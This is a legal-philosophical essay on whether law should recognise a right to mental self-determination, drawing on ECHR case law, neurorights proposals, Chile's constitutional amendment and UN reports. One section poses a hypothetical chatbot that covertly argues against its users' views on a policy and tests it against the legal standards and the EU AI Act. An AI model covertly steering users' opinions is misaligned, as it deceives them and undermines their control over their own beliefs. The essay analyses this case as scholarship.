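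Covert stimulation is instead a problem for Ienca and Andorno, whose test requires harm. If the person feels happier and suffers no side effects, harm is hard to find. Ienca and Andorno could count the loss of control itself as a harm, but then every manipulation without consent would be harmful and the harm requirement would exclude nothing. The other tests work well here. The current would cheer her up whether her life was going well or badly, so Douglas can explain what is wrong with it even if she enjoys the result.

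The restaurant's appetite stimulant is the hardest case for the seriousness threshold. This is awkward because Bublitz and Merkel used the example to show why minds need protection. If a customer feels unusually hungry for an evening, her mental functioning has not been altered in a "substantive" way, yet the restaurant has used her mind for its own profit. Bublitz could set the threshold very low, as the European Court does for the body, where even a cheek swab counts. He could also allow an influence with a small effect to qualify if it seriously reduced the person's control. The second option seems better, since a very low threshold would also cover many ordinary remarks.

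Douglas's test also requires a significant change, so it does not settle the case of the stimulant. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on how an influence enters the mind, so it can apply to a subliminal image as it does to a drug. This answers much of Levy's and Ryberg's criticism. Douglas also applies the test to loot boxes, the randomised rewards in computer games that condition players to keep playing. But the test may forbid too much. Slow music in a shop can relax customers without giving them any reason to relax, and few people would say that it infringes their rights. To exclude such cases, Douglas has to argue that the effect is too small or that the customers have in some sense consented, so his test needs some of the same vague limits as Ligthart's.

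### Criminal offences

Violating a human right is not automatically a crime, so in 2014 Bublitz and Merkel proposed elements of a new offence of severely intervening in another person's mind. Under their proposal, people must not interfere severely with others' mental integrity by "undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". This combines Bublitz's two criteria and adds exploitation, which can cover verbal manipulation as well as drugs.

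They wanted a criminal offence because tort law in many European countries compensates victims but does not punish wrongdoers. A restaurant that profited from spiking its customers' drinks could treat the occasional compensation payment as a business expense.

Bublitz and Merkel concede that terms such as "negative interferences" need further explanation, but reply that no legal definition can resolve every case in advance. This reply is less reassuring for a crime than for a human right. A court applying a vague human right usually requires a state to change its practice or pay compensation, whereas someone convicted of a vague offence may go to prison for conduct he could not have known was criminal.

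The French offence of fraudulently abusing a person's ignorance or weakness, which Bublitz and Merkel discuss, is narrower and so avoids some of this vagueness. When they wrote, it protected minors and people whose particular vulnerability, for instance through age or illness, was apparent or known to the offender. It also protected people in psychological or physical subjection caused by serious or repeated pressure, or by techniques capable of impairing their judgement. In each case, the abuse had to lead the victim to act, or refrain from acting, in a way that seriously harmed her.

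That last condition makes the offence easier to prove, but it also means the law mainly protects people from the consequences of manipulated decisions. A guru who persuades a dependent follower to sign over her house could be guilty, but someone who secretly made her happier would not be, because nothing she did would have harmed her.

In 1999, a Swiss commission on sects made a proposal closer to Bublitz and Merkel's. It would have punished repeated and systematic acts aimed at impairing another person's capacity for autonomous judgement or making her dependent. The wording Bublitz and Merkel quote does not require a harmful decision. A Swedish commission likewise recommended an offence of "improper influence".

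### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot covertly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic comes up, and after several weeks their opinions have hardly changed on average. But a single conversation in which it openly tries to persuade them changes their opinions a good deal. The verdicts on this case are again inferences from the wording of the tests.

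In this case, the open conversation had a larger effect than the covert campaign. If size of effect were the only test, the conversation would be more suspect, though few people would want to ban it. The campaign would be objectionable under a test of concealment alone, even though it barely worked.

By Bublitz's control criterion, both kinds of persuasion are indirect, because users perceive the arguments and can reject them. The covert campaign does reduce users' control, since they cannot allow for a purpose they don't know about. But a drug would reduce it much more, and Bublitz's presumption in favour of indirect influence would probably permit the campaign. Under Ienca and Andorno's test, neither case would count as a violation, because the chatbot does not directly manipulate neural signals.

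The result of Douglas's test depends on how the persuasion works. The process is sensitive to reasons if users change their minds because they find the arguments convincing, even if the chatbot conceals its aim, but less sensitive if they give in because they have heard the same claim so often. Either way, the covert campaign's effect on most users is probably too small to count as significant.

A few people may change much more than the average, and a small shift across millions of voters could decide a close election. But an individual right is poorly suited to addressing such a shift, since hardly any voter would have much to complain about. Covert persuasion may still be wrong because it is deceptive, and the law can address deception without determining how much it changed anyone's mind.

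Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does this only in part. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, which resembles the French offence, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

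The hidden campaign might well count as deceptive, but a small shift in opinion is not yet a decision, and significant harm would be hard to show. The ban would probably not apply to an AI-controlled device that secretly made its user happier either, unless her new mood led her to make a harmful choice. Bublitz's right would cover the device either way, because the right protects her mind even when she makes no decision.

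## Whether a separate right is needed

A right to mental self-determination could enter the law in two ways. States could proclaim it as a new human right, or courts and United Nations bodies could interpret existing rights as already including it. Istace (2025), in *Establishing Neurorights*, calls the second way derivation. In 1991, for example, a UN committee derived a right to adequate housing from the right to an adequate standard of living. By contrast, the UN Human Rights Council recognised the right to a healthy environment as a separate right in 2021.

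Whether a right is derived from another right or stands on its own can affect what it covers and when the state may limit it. A derived right covers nothing that the original right doesn't cover, and if the state may limit the original, it may limit the derived right too. A self-standing right can have its own scope and its own conditions for justified interference, though lawyers then have to work out how it fits with other rights.

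### What a new right would add

According to *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination*, Bublitz wants a new, self-standing right because the existing ones leave gaps. Istace quotes a further argument from the 2020 chapter, that legal systems have an "inherent desire for lex specialis, for reductions of complexity through concretely tailored rules". A *lex specialis* is a specific rule that takes priority over a general one. If an employer made its staff wear a device that keeps them alert, a judge could start from a right that protects the mind, instead of assembling an answer from privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought. The same right could apply to drugs, advertisements and nudging (steering people by changing how their choices are presented).

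This is a good argument for specific rules, but it doesn't show that they should be human rights. Human rights are general by design, and a parliament can write a tailored rule about alertness devices into employment law.

Michalowski calls the proposal "interesting and thought-provoking" but questions the need for it. Istace cites her reply for the view that if existing rights can protect people well enough, a new one would need compelling additional arguments. He also quotes her remark that there is a "dearth of conceptual thinking" about the scope and limits of legal protection of the mind. Proposals for new rights help expose this problem, so Bublitz's proposal could be useful even if no state adopted it.

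Michalowski's most specific suggestion is that one might argue under Article 8(1) of the ECHR for "a prima facie right to use mind-changing tools", meaning a qualified right. If she is correct, European law may already include the freedom to change one's own mind, which is the part of mental self-determination that the coherence argument supported least.

### Self-determination under Article 8

Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen develop this suggestion most fully in *Minds, Freedoms and Rights* (2026), their book on neurorehabilitation, the use of neurotechnology to help rehabilitate offenders. They start from the European Court's case law on private life, in which a right to self-determination emerged gradually. In an early case, the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that private life includes forming relationships with other people to develop one's personality, but denied that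 it includes the freedom to keep a dog. In *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), a case about assisted suicide, the Court noted that it had never established a right to self-determination under Article 8, but treated personal autonomy as an important principle for interpreting the article. In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), which concerned the fate of a woman's embryos, it held that private life includes a right to self-determination.

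Article 8 protects intimate choices, such as those about sexual relations, gender identity and whether to become a genetic parent, but it doesn't extend to everything people want to do. When hunters challenged a hunting ban in *Friend and Countryside Alliance v. United Kingdom*, the Court found hunting "too far removed" from their personal autonomy, even though they enjoyed it.

Ligthart and colleagues argue that changing one's own mind is intimate enough for the Court to protect. The Court already protects choices about one's body, and the brain is part of the body. If protection depends instead on how closely a choice bears on a person's identity, little is closer to that identity than her mental life. She also needs some control over her mental states to develop a personality of her own. A man who can't restrain his urge to lash out has less control over who he becomes, even if he can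 still decide to be generous.

They prefer this route to freedom of thought, which may not cover feelings or impulse control. Freedom of thought is also absolute, so the state could never block access to a mind-changing device, even one likely to do great harm. Article 8 is more flexible. In *Pretty*, the Court accepted a blanket ban on assisted suicide because relaxing it would create "clear risks of abuse", and a government could defend a ban on a drug or brain stimulator in the same way.

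Article 8 rarely obliges states to provide anything. In *Sentges v. the Netherlands*, a man with a degenerative muscle disease wanted the state to supply a robotic arm, which would have given him more self-determination. The Court assumed that his request was linked closely enough to his private life, but declared the complaint inadmissible. He already had an electric wheelchair with an adapted joystick, and the Court thought national authorities were better placed to decide how to spend health funds. Ligthart and colleagues still think that a state might sometimes owe an offender neurorehabilitation, for instance if unwanted sexual urges make it extremely hard for him not to offend. After *Sentges*, he would probably need to show that the state had offered him no reasonable alternative.

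The main advantage of this route is that Article 8 already binds states and a court enforces it. It also gives the freedom to change one's own mind a clearer legal basis than Bublitz's arguments do. But the intimacy requirement could leave much of that freedom unprotected. A woman who takes a drug to dull a traumatic memory has a strong claim. A student who takes a stimulant to revise for longer has a weaker one, and the Court may see someone who takes LSD for fun as similar to the hunters. Ligthart and colleagues could reply that any change to one's own mind is intimate, whatever its purpose, but the right would then cover drinking coffee, and the requirement would exclude little.

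The route is also less developed for interference by others, which they place under the right to mental integrity, where it is still unsettled which effects are "sufficiently adverse". Self-determination might help here too. In *M.C. v. Bulgaria*, Judge Tulkens wrote that rape infringes both the right to personal integrity and the right to autonomy. By the same reasoning, someone who secretly gives a woman antidepressants takes a decision about her mind away from her, even if the drug makes her happier. The Court has not yet applied the idea to minds in this way, so this argument only shows what Article 8 could cover.

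### The case against neurorights

In *Novel Neurorights*, published two years after his chapter, Bublitz rejects another set of proposed rights. The Neurorights Initiative, which the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste leads at Columbia University, wanted human rights law to include rights to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias. Bublitz asks the Initiative to stop lobbying for all five.

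Bublitz worries that if every important interest becomes a human right, the resulting inflation will strip human rights of the special force that makes them worth having. He therefore adapts Occam's razor, arguing that "human rights should not be multiplied without necessity" and that whoever proposes a new one must show the need for it. New rights also restrict what voters can decide. Strict protection of brain data, for example, could obstruct useful research.

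He also accuses the Initiative of neglecting existing law. It had reasoned that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has no provisions to deal with the risks of neurotechnology because its drafters could hardly have imagined such technology in 1948. Bublitz replies that drafters word human rights abstractly so that they will apply to cases nobody foresaw. Courts and treaty bodies have also developed the law a great deal since 1948.

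His third complaint is that the Initiative focuses too much on the brain. Search histories, bank records and phone location records can also be very revealing, and he sees no good reason to give brain data its own legal regime. He also asks why the privacy of the mind should differ in principle from the privacy of the bedroom.

Bublitz then tests the five rights against criteria for new human rights that the legal scholar Philip Alston proposed in 1984. As Bublitz summarises them, a new right should:

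- protect something of fundamental importance;
- matter in societies whose values differ widely;
- fit existing human rights law without just repeating it;
- stand a real chance of winning very broad agreement among states;
- be precise enough for people to tell who owes what to whom.

Bublitz finds the rights to identity and free will too vague, and a right to mental privacy redundant because the general right to privacy implies it. Countries disagree too much about enhancement to agree on a right to augmentation. Algorithmic bias is a real problem, but he thinks lawmakers should deal with it as part of a broader debate about regulating AI.

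### Did Bublitz change his mind?

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Bublitz's own proposal. The right to mental self-determination protects minds against many kinds of influence, so it has no special focus on the brain. He also took existing law into account in 2020, when he wrote that "anchors exist upon which a mind-protecting right can be established", as Istace quotes him.

The demand that a new right be necessary is harder to reconcile with the chapter, because Bublitz finds far fewer gaps in existing rights in his later work. barnoldlaw's *Neurotech* (2025), a blog post, reproduces a long passage from his 2024 article in which he argues that established rights, reasonably interpreted, protect people against "virtually all conceivable threats by neurotechnologies". He concludes that no evident gap is large enough to require new rights. In his 2025 interview with the UOC, he calls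 the idea of neurorights "misguided" and warns that new rights might protect people less than the ones they already have.

These statements are about neurotechnology, so he could still believe that the law has gaps on advertising or nudging. His confidence in existing rights also depends on his own interpretations of them, which he acknowledges courts may not accept. One of these rights is mental integrity, which he calls "nascent", as he did in the title of the 2020 chapter. In 2024, he thus seems to interpret an existing right as providing much of what he wanted from the new one in 2020. Istace even thinks that the 2020 suggestion need not be read as choosing between new and derived rights. But if Michalowski describes the chapter correctly, Bublitz did ask for a new self-standing right, and he seems to have changed his mind on that point.

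The freedom to change one's own mind has also become less prominent in his work. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) want to keep non-medical brain implants off the market until researchers can test their mental effects and regulators have suitable rules. They also want to ban such implants for children. They base the proposal on the rights to privacy, health and mental integrity, using all three to protect people from the technology.

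A qualified right to mental self-determination could allow such a moratorium. Bublitz and colleagues argue that users can't make informed decisions while the effects of implants are so uncertain, and that competition at work might pressure people into accepting them. But if adults have a right to alter their minds by whatever means they choose, supporters of a moratorium have to explain why adults may not knowingly accept an uncertain risk. In the interview, Bublitz credits advocates of cognitive liberty with helping psychedelic drugs return to medicine, but he leaves open whether that liberty extends beyond medical uses.

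### Alston's criteria applied to mental self-determination

According to *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, Ienca and Andorno argued that the four rights they proposed, which include cognitive liberty, satisfy Alston's criteria. Mental self-determination does better than the Initiative's five rights, but it has some of the same problems.

The proposed right clearly reflects an important value. Even people who oppose a new right usually agree that the law should protect minds, and disagree only about how. Its relevance across different value systems is less certain because, as Istace points out, ideas of autonomy vary between cultures. Probably every society has reason to object when officials secretly drug people, but one that values religious duty or family authority more than individual choice may see less reason to let people alter their own minds however they like.

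The right would be consistent with existing human rights law but might duplicate it. Istace tolerates some overlap as long as a new right adds distinct protection. If Ligthart and colleagues are right about Article 8, a right to mental self-determination would add little in Europe. It would add more under the ICCPR, where the Human Rights Committee has said less about self-determination as part of privacy.

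Lack of consensus is the most serious obstacle, at least for the freedom to change one's own mind. When Bublitz rejects a right to mental augmentation, he points out that people across cultures reasonably disagree about the importance of nature and the sanctity of the body, and that three international treaties already regulate much of pharmaceutical enhancement. Both points also count against the freedom he proposes. States that have suppressed the recreational drug trade for decades are unlikely to proclaim a human right to take those drugs. A right that only protected against interference by others would have a much better chance.

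Bublitz objects that a right to free will would be imprecise because philosophers have argued about the concept for centuries. "Self-determination" is open to a similar objection, and the rival tests for impermissible influence lead to different results even in fairly simple cases. He could reply with his own distinction between vagueness at the edges of a right, which all human rights have, and uncertainty about its core. Spiking someone's drink to change her mood is a clear enough core case. But he also says that a right against manipulation needs a theory of manipulation, and the right to mental self-determination needs one just as much.

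In 2022, Bublitz accepted that splitting a new right off from an existing one can sometimes be useful for "doctrinal or symbolic purposes", provided there are compelling reasons. The best doctrinal reason here is that protection for the mind is scattered across several rights with different thresholds. A single right could bring that protection together, but courts could do the same by treating mental integrity as they already treat bodily integrity, which would be a smaller step. The scattered protection would become a compelling reason for a separate right if courts refused to take that step, but they have had few occasions to decide whether to take it.

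The symbolic reason for a new right is that it would draw attention to the mind and give campaigners something to rally around. Istace grants this but thinks it matters mainly while an idea is gaining support, and that more substantive considerations should guide regulation. The symbolism could also backfire, because if states announced that people needed a new right against mental interference, a government accused of such interference could argue that the old rights had never prohibited it.

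### Chile, UNESCO and the United Nations

Chile has gone furthest in writing new protection into law. In 2021 it amended Article 19 of its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law specially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. The Chilean Supreme Court has since ruled in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, a case about a headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, who brought the case, had campaigned for neurorights as a senator. According to Moreira and Vilaça (2026) in *Neurorights*, the court stressed that companies need specific and informed consent to process brain data, and warned that they might reuse or sell the data or identify the people it came from.

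Moreira and Vilaça think the case shows that ordinary data protection isn't enough for brain data. The case is much weaker evidence for a right to mental self-determination, because the headset recorded Girardi's brain activity without altering his mind, and the dispute was about who could use the recordings. The amendment's special protection also shares the focus on the brain that Bublitz criticises, so only its more general reference to mental integrity could cover a manipulative advertisement. Other scholars doubt that the amendment adds anything to privacy and the other rights Chileans already had.

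Brazil has not yet chosen between these approaches. One bill would prohibit manipulating people's brains without their consent, another would add neural data to the data protection law, and a proposed constitutional amendment would protect mental integrity. All three were still before Congress in April 2026. Moreira and Vilaça recommend combining new interpretations of the constitution with a few targeted statutes, which is close to what Bublitz advised in 2022.

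UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee at first recommended both developing the interpretation of existing rights and proclaiming new ones, perhaps in a universal declaration on human rights and neurotechnology. But according to Istace, a later UNESCO background report suggested that neurorights include certain existing human rights. In 2025 UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

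Even the campaigners for new rights do not rely on them entirely. JMIR's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* reports that the Neurorights Foundation, which also advocates the five rights, examined seven human rights treaties and concluded that brain data needed amendments or new rights. A 2022 report by the foundation also recommends further interpretation of current treaties, non-binding international instruments, and a code of conduct for states and companies.

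In 2022, the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study the question. Istace reports that a preliminary draft from February 2024 did not recommend considering new rights, and Ligthart describes the final report as leaning towards strengthening established ones. The Committee wants the UN treaty bodies to write new general comments, which are authoritative interpretations of a treaty, and to give priority to mental and bodily integrity. Istace doubts that general comments are ideal for this, because each usually deals with a single right, while neurotechnology affects several.

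The Committee's choice counts against a separate right, but not necessarily against protecting what Bublitz wanted that right to cover. In its final report, the Committee warns that neurotechnologies could violate personal integrity by endangering people's "autonomous control over their body and mind". If the treaty bodies adopt that wording, the right to mental integrity will protect much of what Bublitz called mental self-determination, at least against interference by others.
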